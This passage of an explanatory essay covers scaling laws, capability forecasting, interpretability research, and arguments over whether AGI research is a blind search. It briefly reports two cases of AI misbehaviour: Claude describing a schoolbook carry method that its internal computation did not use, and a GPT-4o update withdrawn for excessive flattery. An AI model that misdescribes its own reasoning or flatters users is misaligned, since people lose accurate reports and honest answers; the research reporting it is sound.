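The formula summarizes experimental results, and *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that two general-purpose curve-fitting methods predicted the same data more accurately. One of them was also used to work out how to divide computation, and the result was similar to the formula's. Still, such fits can hold far beyond the models used to produce them. The 2026 report on Delphi, an open series of language models described in FriendliAI's *About Delphi*, is titled *Scaling Laws That Extrapolate 300× Past the Fit*.

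### Predicting what a model will be able to do

A developer who knows the next model's error still doesn't know which abilities the model will have. The error is an average over all kinds of text, and an ability may affect very few tokens. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and the probability a model assigns to the right answer rises from 1% to 99%. The error on those tokens falls from 4.6 to 0.01, but the average error falls by less than 0.0005.

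Steady improvement can also look like a sudden jump in test scores. If a problem takes ten steps and a model gets each step right 70% of the time, it solves the problem about 3% of the time. At 90% per step it succeeds about 35% of the time, and at 95%, about 60%.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling. On only 18 (39%) did scores improve smoothly and predictably as prediction error fell. On the others, scores got worse, rose before falling, jumped suddenly, varied too much to predict, or showed no trend. Small choices also changed the results. On one test of answering questions in conversation, which of two bodies of training text came out better depended on whether the researchers measured prediction error on web pages or on computer code.

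Lourie and colleagues used data from two earlier projects with fairly small models, so the 39% may not hold elsewhere. There is also evidence that abilities depend on error in an orderly way. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), an overview of this research, reports that models trained on the same data have the same abilities when they reach the same error, even if their architectures differ. But developers may not know which abilities go with a given error until they train a model that reaches it.

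One obstacle is that small models score close to zero on hard tests, which leaves no trend to extend. At Stanford, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, got round this by giving the models help. For instance, they showed a model the first part of a worked solution, or the whole solution with some of its words hidden. Accuracy rose smoothly with the amount of help, and more help had much the same effect as a larger model. In its simplest form, their formula is

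accuracy = σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃),

where C is the logarithm of the model's size or training computation, H is the amount of help, and σ is again an S-shaped curve. The researchers fitted the three β values to small models with varying amounts of help, then set H to zero to predict how a large model would do unaided.

They tried this on the Delphi models with a set of school mathematics problems. In the most accurate version, a stronger model that could see the solution influenced each word of the answer. Using models trained with at most 10^20 operations, they predicted the score of one trained with 10^23, a thousand times as many, to within three percentage points. The true score was 25.9%, and an ordinary extrapolation was 13 points too low. Across several families of models and three tests, hints reduced the median forecast error from 21 points to 4.3.

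This is a large improvement, but it requires a test of the ability, so it cannot reveal one that nobody has thought to test. Most versions also require worked solutions. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) looks inside the network instead and predicts when induction heads will appear during training. Induction heads are components that continue a repeated pattern, so if "Mrs Dalloway" occurred earlier in a text, they make "Dalloway" more likely after the next "Mrs". Researchers already knew what induction heads do and how to detect them, but they don't know this about the mechanisms a model uses to write a proof.

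Forecasts of overall capability don't have to name a specific ability. Ho and colleagues extended the trend in their combined benchmark score and predicted a rise of 1.8 units in three years, twice the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5. They call the forecast naive because it does not account for what drives the trend. Reasoning models, for example, set every new top score after October 2024. The Chinchilla formula would not have predicted these advances either, since it leaves out reinforcement learning.

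### How a model adds 36 and 59

Researchers might predict abilities better if they knew how networks produce their answers. They can record and alter every number inside a network, but tests of neuroscience's methods on a microprocessor suggest that complete access is not enough to understand a system. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces some of the computations in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic.

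Researchers trained a substitute for part of the model, made of 30 million components called features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many respond to something a person can name, such as Texas or a number ending in 6. For each question, the researchers drew a graph of how the active features affected one another and the answer. These graphs describe the substitute, so the researchers tested them by suppressing features in the original model and checking whether its output changed as expected.

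When Claude adds 36 and 59, it uses two routes at the same time. One estimates the sum, with features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 leading to a feature for a sum near 92. The other finds the last digit. Features for a first number ending in 6 and a second ending in 9 activate a feature for that pair of digits, which works like an entry in a memorised addition table and leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. The two routes then combine to give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

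When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the method children learn at school, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1 and then add the tens. The graph showed the same two routes as before and no sign of the school method. Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch arises because the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to do sums through whatever adjustments reduced its error.

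The feature for 6 and 9 is also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic, such as a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to predict the year of publication. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. This is good evidence that the feature carries out addition and that the model reuses one mechanism in very different situations.

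Lindsey and colleagues obtained satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from these successes. Even in those, they think they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms. Their substitute also leaves out attention. It takes as given which earlier words the model draws on, so the graphs do not explain why the model draws on those words. In the *Polymer* example, they can explain the addition but not fully how the model detects that the citation requires it.

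### Can researchers read single neurons?

Lindsey and colleagues built a substitute because the network's own units, called neurons, seemed impossible to interpret. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons has to use the same neuron for unrelated concepts.

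Some researchers now think this was too pessimistic. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that neurons describe a computation about as compactly as learned features do. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). He estimated that roughly 90% of neurons in an open model, Qwen3-32B, have one main job, counting positive and negative activity separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons by its most generous measure.

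On this account, many neurons seem to respond to unrelated things only because their function has broadened. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually responded to "do it yourself", which contains neither sequence. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and the audits preliminary. The percentages depend on how weak an activation must be before researchers ignore it, and on what they count as one function.

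A better test of a description is whether it predicts what the neuron does. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to the essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. A second model used the descriptions to distinguish text that activated a neuron from random text, and was right 95% of the time. This is a fairly easy test, because random text usually has nothing to do with the neuron. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and substituted activity simulated from its description. This repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. They accept that some neurons do have unrelated functions.

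Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers in an Anthropic programme, looked instead at what neurons contribute to the output. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, they found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in a Llama model makes the same contribution for two unrelated inputs. It makes the word "John" more likely both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. Facts are still spread across neurons, and making a model get one wrong usually requires changing many of them.

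The number of neurons may be a bigger obstacle to understanding a model than what each one does. Tigges and colleagues silenced the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the parts of Goodfire's model they studied, and the model's error rose by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same rise in error in 23 open models. Larger models needed more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. The original test on Goodfire's model kept about 8% of the neurons it covered, but it left out a part of the network that is always on. With that part included, the model needed 12% of its active neurons to stay within the 2.9% limit.

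Even with an accurate label for every neuron, nobody could follow a 286,000-part explanation of one word, so researchers would still need a shorter account of what the neurons do together. Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to understand fully how networks work. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within about 18 months, such as finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. His stated reasons have more to do with urgency than with any finding that full understanding is impossible.

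### Why does training work?

Mathematicians have tried to explain why gradient descent finds good weights. It makes only small changes that reduce the error, so it could get stuck at weights that no small change improves, even when much better ones exist. LeCun blamed the field's long neglect of neural networks on the lack of a guarantee that this wouldn't happen.

In 2018 Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler showed that when a network's layers are extremely wide, each weight has to move only a tiny distance to fit the data, because there are so many weights. Over such short distances, the output changes almost in proportion to the change in the weights, and the error is shaped like a bowl, with no dips where training could get stuck. Other theorists soon used this idea to prove that gradient descent can make sufficiently wide finite networks fit their training data.

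The same argument limits what the proofs explain. If the weights barely move, the network's internal features barely change, so it relies on the random ones it started with. But Claude's feature for sums ending in 5 formed during training. The proofs therefore describe an unusually simple form of training that leaves out much of what interpretability researchers find.

Researchers also do not fully understand why trained networks do well on new examples. The traditional explanation for other methods was that a model too simple to memorise its training data has to find a general pattern. In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang, Moritz Hardt and others trained image-recognition networks on photographs with random labels, and the networks learned the labels perfectly. This showed that the networks could memorise, so limited capacity could not explain why the same networks generalised when the labels were correct.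 For simple linear models, theorists can prove that gradient descent, started from zero, finds the smallest weights that fit the data, which often favours simple patterns. That proof does not apply to the networks behind language models.

Researchers also have theories of why error falls so smoothly. In one, from 2023, Eric Michaud, Max Tegmark and colleagues suppose that predicting text requires a great many separate skills, and that a network learns the most frequently useful ones first. If the k-th skill is useful with a frequency proportional to 1/k^(1+a), the avoidable error left after learning n skills is roughly proportional to 1/n^a. With a at 0.35, learning ten times as many skills would reduce the avoidable error to about 45% of its earlier value. Each skill might appear suddenly, but there are so many that the total error falls smoothly.

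This would explain how a model's error can be predictable when its abilities are not. But the theory does not identify the skills in a large model or specify which will come next. Lourie and colleagues think the field still needs a theory that explains why scaling is predictable and exactly when it isn't. They are hopeful because training networks used to be notoriously difficult and became routine as researchers learned how to choose the architecture, the starting weights and the optimizer. For now, a developer with a new architecture has to train a series of models to find out how well it scales.

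## Is the search for AGI like walking a maze blind?

Training a series of models to find out how well a new design scales is a kind of trial and error, which works only if people can tell a better result from a worse one. According to the blind-search argument, people looking for AGI cannot do this, because they don't understand what they are looking for. The argument has four premises:

1. To build AGI, researchers have to reproduce the abilities that human cognition provides.
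2. Nobody understands how human cognition works.
3. People who do not understand their target have no usable sign of getting nearer to it.
4. People with no such sign cannot tell which steps lead towards the target.

If all four are true, researchers cannot tell which steps lead towards AGI.

Few people dispute that AGI has to match human abilities, since that is roughly what the term means. Nobody can explain how a brain forms a plan, so the claim that we don't understand those abilities is largely right too. Having no sign of progress is much the same as being unable to tell which steps are progress. The argument therefore depends on premise 3, that people need to understand a target before they can have any sign of getting nearer to it.

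A search can make progress without anyone understanding how the thing sought works. Farmers bred cows that gave more milk long before anyone knew about genes, because they could measure the milk, and evolution produced human intelligence without understanding anything. A pessimist therefore needs the narrower claim that the signs AGI researchers use are too unreliable to guide them. How reliable a sign has to be can partly be calculated.

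### A maze with 20 forks

A maze has 20 forks in a row, each with a left and a right branch, and only one sequence of turns leads to the exit. A walker who takes a wrong turn finds out only at the end and has to start again. With no information, a walker who guesses at random on every walk has a (1/2)^20 chance of getting all 20 turns right, so finding the exit takes 1,048,576 walks on average.

Now suppose there is a hint at each fork and the walker always follows it. If each hint is right with probability p, and the mistakes fall at random on every walk, the average number of walks is

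1/p^20.

Alternatively, the maze may have no hints, but it may have a recognisable landmark on the correct path after every fifth fork. The walker guesses five turns, looks for the landmark, and tries that stretch again if it isn't there.

| What the walker has | Average number of tries |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,048,576 |
| Hints that are right 60% of the time | about 27,000 |
| Hints that are right 90% of the time | about 8 |
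| Hints that are right 40% of the time | about 91 million |
| No hints, but a landmark after every fifth fork | 128, each at a single stretch |

Hints that are right 60% of the time are slightly better than coin tosses, but they save more than 97% of the walking because the advantage multiplies over 20 forks. For the same reason, hints that are right 40% of the time are far worse than coin tosses. The harm comes from trusting them, because a walker who knew they were usually wrong could do the opposite and be right 60% of the time.

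Landmarks help because the walker can keep the turns that have already worked. Getting five turns right by luck takes 32 tries on average, and there are four stretches, so the total is 4 × 32 = 128 tries. If the landmarks were ten forks apart, the total would be 2 × 1,024 = 2,048.

Understanding cognition would be like having a map of the maze, which would give perfect hints. A walker who knows nothing about the layout can still get useful hints by feeling a draught from the exit. Whether the search is blind therefore depends on how good the hints are, and understanding is only one source of them.

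Real research has some advantages over walking this maze. There may be several routes to AGI, and thousands of people are searching at once and can share what they find. But nobody knows how many forks there are, and each extra one doubles a blind walker's work.

### Signals of progress

The most precise signal that developers have is a model's prediction error on text kept out of its training data. It shows even very small improvements, and developers can often use scaling laws to predict it for much larger models. But Arkil Patel, a machine-learning researcher, points out that it is "only weakly tied to the capabilities we care about", and that two models with nearly the same error may perform very differently on a particular task. GPT-4.5, for example, had low error but modest benchmark scores. Patel is looking for a task-specific signal that improves as smoothly as prediction error, starting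 from worked solutions written by people or strong models.

A pessimist can accept that lower prediction error is a kind of progress but doubt that it leads to AGI in practice. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, a 2023 essay on LessWrong, accepts that a model trained on enough different tasks would become fully general in the limit, but argues that this route may be prohibitively inefficient. It quotes a comparison with algorithms that can solve any problem in theory but would need a computer bigger than the universe. Nobody knows how low a model's prediction error would have to be for it to do original neuroscience research, or how to find out before a model can do it.

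Benchmarks measure abilities more directly, but Ho and colleagues call even the best of them narrow glimpses of what AI can do. Benchmark scores also lack a consistent scale. Going from 40% to 50% on a test may take a much bigger improvement in ability than going from 50% to 60%, or a much smaller one. This makes benchmarks a poor measure of how far away AGI is. The uneven scale matters less for the blind-search argument, which is about direction, because a researcher choosing between two methods only needs to know which one is better.

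A more serious problem is that a better score may not mean a better system. The simplest case is a model that has trained on the test questions. But the LessWrong essay describes a problem that remains even when the questions are new. A model may win a newly invented game just by blending strategies from two similar games it already knows. Asking the model to invent a new field of science would test generality much better, but according to the essay, probably only a strongly superhuman system would pass. On this view, people have no way to tell an advanced system that falls short of AGI from a weak AGI. The essay's remark that language models had produced no scientific breakthroughs is out of date, but it is still hard to judge how new a problem is.

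In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a debate published on the same forum, one participant raises a related objection. The participant argues that children mostly work out for themselves what a chair is and only then connect the idea with the word, whereas language models pick up ideas that people have already put into text. If the ability to form new ideas independently is what makes a system general, a test of whether a model understands chairs doesn't measure that ability, because a copied idea could earn the same score as an independently formed one.

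Usefulness to users is a third signal. People bring problems that no benchmark designer thought of, and they notice when an answer fails in practice. But a spreadsheet is useful without being a step towards AGI, and users also reward things other than ability. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively flattering, and said it had put too much weight on short-term feedback from users.

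None of these signals has to be good enough by itself. If three signals at a fork are each right 60% of the time and their errors are unrelated, the majority is right about 65% of the time, which reduces the 27,000 walks in the maze to about 5,900. Real signals have partly related errors, because the same companies choose the training data, the tests and the products. Still, a method that lowers prediction error, raises scores on many different benchmarks and helps users with unfamiliar problems is more promising than one that only lowers prediction error.

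According to Scientific American's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Not as Imminent as You Might Think*, AI is trapped in a "local minimum" in which companies pursue benchmarks instead of foundational ideas. A local minimum is a point where no small change helps, so gradient descent can get stuck there. If the article is right, the usual signs of progress could all agree and still keep researchers on the wrong approach.

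### Climbing a tree to reach the moon

The best-known version of this worry comes from the philosopher Dreyfus (1965). In the early 1960s, the computer scientists Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman had written that AI was making tangible progress, which they defined as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* that by this definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim tangible progress towards flight to the moon. The mistake is to treat an early success as evidence that more of the same work will eventually reach the goal. Dreyfus later called it the first-step fallacy, a name he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel.

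Dreyfus saw a recurring pattern of dramatic early results followed by unexpected difficulty. Five US government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation over ten years. Researchers had quickly built automatic dictionaries, but their programs still couldn't choose the right meaning of a word from its context. In chess, one of the field's leaders had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world champion within a decade. In 1960, a program by that researcher and two other leaders of the field had lost to a ten-year-old beginner.

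He thought these difficulties had a common cause. A chess program examined possible moves one by one, and the number of possibilities grew exponentially with the number of moves it looked ahead. He argued that a good human player is vaguely aware of the whole position, notices that part of the board looks promising, and only then starts to calculate. If he was right, a faster program of the same kind would never play like a master. He compared the field to alchemy, as Rahimi would half a century later. Papert (1968) replied from MIT with a memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus: A Budget of Fallacies*.

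In chess, scaling up the existing method was enough. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 largely by examining around 200 million positions a second, an approach Dreyfus had thought hopeless. Translation supports him better, because the programs that translate well came from a different method, trained neural networks, rather than from bigger dictionaries and more grammar rules. But Dreyfus had also expected that such abilities would require machines "of an entirely different sort" from digital computers, and neural networks run on digital computers.

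Dreyfus was right that early success does not prove a method will reach its goal, but early success does not suggest the method will fail either. Dreyfus knew this, so he also relied on evidence that progress had slowed. By the same test, deep learning looks better than the AI of 1965, because the leading models' combined benchmark scores have kept rising. This is only moderate evidence, since a method that is a dead end can also improve steadily until it nears its limit.

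Pessimists who think AGI is separate from today's AI need a reason to expect a gap. The LessWrong essay argues that general intelligence is either present or absent, or nearly so, and that a system with it works completely differently from one without it. A commenter doubted this because people had made the same assumption about logic, planning, strategic games, language and art, and engineers had managed each of these without building a general mind. The commenter added that even if there is a threshold, it could be very low. Some extremely simple computers can, given enough time and memory, compute anything that a complicated one can, and perhaps neural networks of the 1990s had already passed a similar threshold for cognition.

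The essay's author replied that if there were no such threshold, people would find some animals incomprehensible. An octopus, for instance, might regularly benefit from doing things that no human could explain. But people can generally understand why animals do what they do. This is weak evidence, since animals may be understandable only because most of what they do is simple by human standards. Neither side can settle the dispute by observing current systems, which favours the pessimists.

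### A robot in a deceptive maze

In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) used simulated mazes to test whether getting nearer to a goal is a good guide to reaching it. A small neural network steered a simulated robot that had sensors for walls and for the direction of the exit. An evolutionary algorithm produced the networks by repeatedly making altered copies of those with the highest reward and letting each new network steer the robot for a fixed time. Each run tested up to 250,000 networks.

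In some runs the reward was for ending close to the exit. In others it was for ending somewhere new, whether or not that was close to the exit. The formula for novelty was

ρ(x) = (1/k) × Σ dist(x, μᵢ),

where x is the place where the robot stopped, the μᵢ are the k nearest places where other robots had stopped, and dist is the square of the distance between two places. Suppose k is 3. If the nearest places are 1, 2 and 3 units away, the reward is (1 + 4 + 9)/3, or about 4.7. A robot stuck in a corner where many others have also got stuck earns almost nothing. In a third set of runs, the rewards were random.

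| Maze | Rewarding nearness | Rewarding novelty | Random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs succeeded | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | not tested |

The hard maze has dead ends that come close to the exit, and the only way through leads away from the exit first. Rewarding robots for getting close to the exit therefore drew them into the dead ends and kept them there, and it did no better than rewarding them at random. When robots were rewarded for novelty instead, reaching a dead end was no longer rewarded once enough robots had been there, and the easiest way to reach somewhere new was to get further through the maze.

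Lehman and Stanley call a problem like this deceptive. Their everyday example is a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when the victim pulls. To get free, the victim has to push the fingers further in. They also found deception in a harder task, evolving networks to make a simulated two-legged robot walk. When they rewarded distance, the robots walked 2.88 metres on average in 15 seconds, and the best one walked 6.8 metres. When they rewarded novelty, the average was 4.04 metres and the best was 13.7. Early attempts at a regular stepping motion usually made the robot fall, so rewarding distance tended to eliminate the motion the robots needed to learn.

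These results support the pessimists' claim that a sensible measure of progress can be misleading. This may also happen in deep learning, if Gundlach and colleagues are right that some good methods might make small models worse. The results also weaken premise 3, because novelty search found the exit without measuring its distance from it.

But novelty search still depended on knowing which aspect of a robot's behaviour to compare. Lehman and Stanley chose the place where the robot stopped, which worked well for a maze. When they instead rewarded robots for stopping at a new distance from the exit, only 11 of 40 runs succeeded, because the method treated robots in different parts of the maze as alike if they were equally far from the exit. They also had to be able to recognise success, which is easy in a maze, but people disagree about what would count as success for AGI.

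Novelty search nearly always failed in the runs with two walls removed. In those runs, the robot could leave the maze and wander through the empty space outside, where almost every stopping place was new. AI research may resemble this open maze more than the closed one, because there is no end to the new and useless things a program could do. Lehman and Stanley warn against concluding that novelty search is better than pursuing an objective. They suggest combining the two, for instance by using novelty to find rough solutions and an objective to improve them.

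Novelty search also doesn't justify the large number of deep-learning papers. The robots earned rewards for behaving differently, regardless of how their networks worked inside, but many papers present a new method that behaves much like the old one.

The history of language models looks more like a search with many objectives than a blind walk through a maze. The researchers who developed attention and residual connections did not need to measure how close they were to AGI, because each group could tell whether its own results had improved. An approach that stops producing improvements in one field may still produce them in another, so research with many goals is less likely to get stuck than research with a single score. This is a reason to worry if most researchers now pursue the same few benchmarks.

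### The no-free-lunch theorems

A few mathematical results seem to support much stronger pessimism. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) explains one that David Wolpert proved in 1996. Averaged over all possible problems of sorting things into two classes, every learner is right about 50% of the time on examples it has not seen.

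Suppose a learner has seen the correct labels for nine items and has to guess the tenth. For every possible problem in which the tenth label is "yes", there is another in which the first nine labels are the same and the tenth is "no". Any method of guessing is right in one and wrong in the other, so if both count equally, no method does better than another on average. In 1997 Wolpert and William Macready proved a similar theorem about search. Averaged over all possible problems, no search method does better than trying options at random. This seems to prove that people who know nothing about a problem can only search blindly.

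The proof depends on giving every possible problem equal weight, and almost all possible problems have no pattern. Goldblum and colleagues measure pattern by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data, which Legg and Hutter also used for environments. Of all strings of ones and zeros of a given length, fewer than one in 500 million can be shortened by 30 bits or more, which is less than four letters of ordinary text. Real-world data does have patterns, which is why people can compress photographs and documents.

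Goldblum and colleagues found that the labels in real datasets are compressible too. A trained network can serve as a compressed description of the labels, because anyone who has the network and the images needs to store only corrections for the network's mistakes. In an invented example, the labels of 50,000 pictures in ten equally common classes take about 166,000 bits to write down directly. If a compressed network takes 40,000 bits and the corrections take 50,000, the total is 90,000. Random labels would almost never allow such a saving. Using real networks and datasets, Goldblum and colleagues ruled out random labels with extremely high confidence.

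They also found that networks favour simple patterns even outside the field they were built for. They took tables of data about airline delays and clicks on adverts, rearranged the numbers into pictures, and trained image-recognition networks on them. The networks generalised well, although the pictures had no meaningful shapes. GPT-3 was more likely to produce simple number sequences than complicated ones, and so were untrained language models with random weights. One kind of network can learn many kinds of real data because the data tend to follow simple patterns and the network is biased towards such patterns.

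In another version of the theorem, which doesn't rely on averages, every learner fails at some task on which another learner succeeds. *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (2020) quotes the conclusion that there cannot be a "cleverest learning machine", since for any such machine there is another that can learn everything it can and more. This rules out a perfectly general learner, much as Goldfeder and colleagues argue that no finite system could do well in every environment. But the theorem also applies to human brains, so it doesn't rule out AGI in the sense of a machine as general as a person.

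The theorems therefore leave the question open. They prove that any successful learner or search method must fit its problems. Deep learning fits a surprisingly wide range of problems, but the theorems don't show whether it fits those that require the abilities current models lack. Goldblum and colleagues studied labels and short sequences, and learning a job over several months is a very different problem.

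### Nine components out of ten

Some people who expect deep learning to lead to AGI argue that researchers need less understanding as they build more of it. Suppose AGI needs ten components and engineers have already built nine. They might have needed a full theory of cognition to design all ten from scratch, but with nine working, a small change to the transformer, tried on a hunch, might be enough. Each component also gives researchers better feedback, because they can add a candidate for the missing part to a working system and see whether the system does more.

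The arithmetic of the maze partly supports this. Suppose the system has ten components, each with 32 possible designs. If researchers could test only the complete system, they would face 32^10 combinations, about a million billion. If they already had nine of the components, they would have only 32 designs left to try.

Pessimists doubt that the remaining part is comparable to the others. It might be much harder, or it might be several parts. If it consists of four components that work only together, there are 32^4, or 1,048,576, combinations to try. That is as many as in the original maze, and the nine finished components don't help with the search. Pennachin and Goertzel's warning about building parts of a mind in isolation also applies here.

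*Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists six unsolved problems: hierarchical planning (breaking a large goal into smaller ones), continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalisation and reliability. According to the post, language models have made no progress on any of them, and the time until AGI depends on how long each one takes to solve, which nobody can predict. The claim of no progress on continual learning agrees with the scores that Hendrycks and colleagues gave for long-term memory storage, but the same claim about generalisation is hard to reconcile with the large gain they found in on-the-spot reasoning.

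Such a list also counts against the blind-search argument. Someone who can name six missing abilities has some idea of what a step towards AGI would look like. Researchers who invented a working method of continual learning would probably notice, because they could teach a model something on Monday and test it on Friday. They would find it much harder to recognise a system that forms new ideas independently, since a system that copied ideas could also score well. The search is most like walking blind where researchers suspect that an ability is missing but have no agreed test for it.

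## Can intelligence be built without being understood?

Some pessimists doubt that people can reach intelligence by following imperfect hints, the way a walker can get through a maze without a map. They think people will have to understand how intelligence works before they can build it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the research institute MIRI and warns that advanced AI could kill everyone, defended a version of this view in two 2008 essays. They are still among the clearest arguments for it, although he has since changed his mind about how far neural networks could go.

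### Copying a brain without knowing why it works

People often argued that neural networks should become intelligent because they resemble the brain. In *Failure by Analogy* (2008), Yudkowsky replied that the two have little in common except that both are webs of connected units, as is an earthworm's brain. Evolution may have built brains out of neurons only because it had no better material, and brains may be intelligent for some other reason. If so, copying the web to produce intelligence is like trying to turn lead into gold by coating it in yellow lemon glaze.

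His test is whether builders can explain why their design should work without mentioning the thing they copied. The Wright brothers could have told someone who had never seen a bird that their aeroplane stays up because its wings push air downwards. People who said that a computer would need 10^17 operations a second, because a brain performs that many, could not pass the test. Without the comparison to the brain, they had no reason to expect intelligence from any particular amount of computation.

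Yudkowsky's *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* (2008) makes the same criticism of five popular plans for building AI. He thought they all appealed to people because they seemed to make understanding intelligence unnecessary. The plans were to run the best neural network on a computer as powerful as a brain, wait for the internet to become complex enough to think, load a computer with common-sense facts, copy a human brain piece by piece, and evolve an AI by simulated natural selection.

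He accepted that two of the five, copying a brain and simulating evolution, would work eventually, though simulating evolution might take a computer the size of the Moon. But he argued that people without insight have no grounds for expecting a particular method to succeed soon, and cannot predict what the resulting AI will do. Like Dreyfus and Rahimi, he compared the field to alchemy. Chemistry seemed impenetrable until people understood it, and then much of it became easy.

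The economist Robin Hanson replied that some systems are just a mass of details and that the record of past insights in AI was not encouraging. Yudkowsky answered that whether a compact theory of intelligence exists is a separate question from how soon people will find it.

In a later LessWrong thread on *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, a reader objected that machine learning routinely produces working algorithms that nobody understands. This is now hard to dispute. Anthropic had to study Claude 3.5 Haiku after training to find out how it adds 36 and 59. Engineers can therefore produce many separate abilities without first understanding the mechanisms behind them, but it is unclear whether this is also true of the abilities that current models lack.

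A reader of *Failure by Analogy* made a different objection, that analogies are good for generating guesses as long as people test them. Deep-learning researchers used the brain in roughly this way. Convolutional networks came from research on cats' vision, and engineers kept them because they recognised images well.

### What the Wright brothers knew

The history of flight supports Yudkowsky less than he suggested. The Wrights calculated lift with a formula that engineers had used for years,

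lift = k × S × V² × C.

S is the area of the wings, V is their speed through the air, and C is a number that depends on the wing's shape and angle. The constant k, known as Smeaton's coefficient, converts these into a force. Its usual value was 0.005, with force in pounds, area in square feet and speed in miles an hour.

The Wrights' gliders of 1900 and 1901 produced much less lift than they had calculated. They concluded from their own measurements that k was closer to 0.0033. In late 1901 they built a small wind tunnel and tested around 200 model wings to find better values of C. Suppose an aircraft has 510 square feet of wing, about as much as their 1903 Flyer, and travels at 30 miles an hour with C at 0.5. The corrected formula gives 757 pounds of lift, slightly more than the Flyer weighed with its pilot. The old constant gives 1,148 pounds, so a designer who used it could have built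 a machine too heavy to fly.

The Wrights had no theory that predicted C from the shape of a wing. Martin Kutta and Nikolai Joukowski worked out the basis of such a theory between 1902 and 1906, and Ludwig Prandtl extended it to whole wings over the following decade or so. The Wrights knew which quantities mattered and measured the ones they could not calculate. Wilbur Wright got the idea of twisting the wings to keep an aircraft level partly from watching buzzards.

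Scaling laws for language models also have constants that nobody can derive from theory, so developers find them by experimenting with small models. But the comparison favours the pessimists in one respect, because the Wrights could weigh their aircraft to find out how much lift they needed, whereas nobody knows how low a model's prediction error has to be for general intelligence.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* uses flight to argue that engineers may not need to understand the brain to build intelligence. In its imagined debate, a sceptic points out that birds soar for long distances without flapping and steer without crashing, and that nobody knows how. These were real mysteries, but engineers could build aeroplanes without solving them. According to the essay, evolution tends to produce complicated and efficient designs even when a simple, wasteful one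 would do. Our brains would therefore look just as mysterious even if a simple network ten times their size were enough for intelligence.

This argument is a good reply to anyone who infers from the brain's complexity that AGI must be far away, but it does not show that a simple design exists. The sceptic in the debate also suggests that engineers might have to repeat evolution's work by training many generations of networks for a lifetime each, which would take far more computation than training one network.

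### Could evolution have been lucky?

Evolution produced human intelligence without understanding anything, so understanding cannot be strictly necessary for building it. Engineers also have advantages over evolution. They can plan several steps ahead and select for intelligence directly, while natural selection favours whatever helps an animal leave descendants.

But evolution's success may tell us little about how hard the task was. Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom examined this problem in a 2012 paper, *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* Intelligent life might evolve on one suitable planet in a thousand, or on one in a billion billion. If the universe is large enough, people exist in either case, and they all find that evolution succeeded on their own planet. In the second case, an engineer who imitated evolution might have to simulate a billion billion planets before one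 produced intelligence. Yudkowsky had allowed for this in 2008, when he wrote that the method would work even if it took "a quintillion planets and not just one".

Shulman and Bostrom replied that some of the evidence avoids this problem. Our existence guarantees that our own ancestors became intelligent, but it doesn't guarantee the same for other animals. Octopuses and crows solve difficult problems. The last common ancestor of octopuses and humans lived more than 500 million years ago and had a very simple nervous system. If complex brains were extremely unlikely to evolve, we would not expect to find several that evolved separately.

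They also considered timing. If evolution had to get through several extremely unlikely steps before a planet became uninhabitable, then on the planets where it succeeded, the steps would typically be spread out over the available time, even if some were much less likely than others. Humans separated from the other apes only a few million years ago, a very short time compared with the history of life, so it would be surprising if several of the unlikely steps came after that.

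How strongly our own existence suggests that intelligence is easy to evolve also depends on an unsettled question about probability. Some philosophers think people should favour theories on which more observers exist, and these theories tend to make intelligence easy to evolve. Others reject this rule because it seems to let people draw conclusions about the size of the universe without observing it. The evidence from other animals is useful either way, though much less so for language and science, which only humans have developed.
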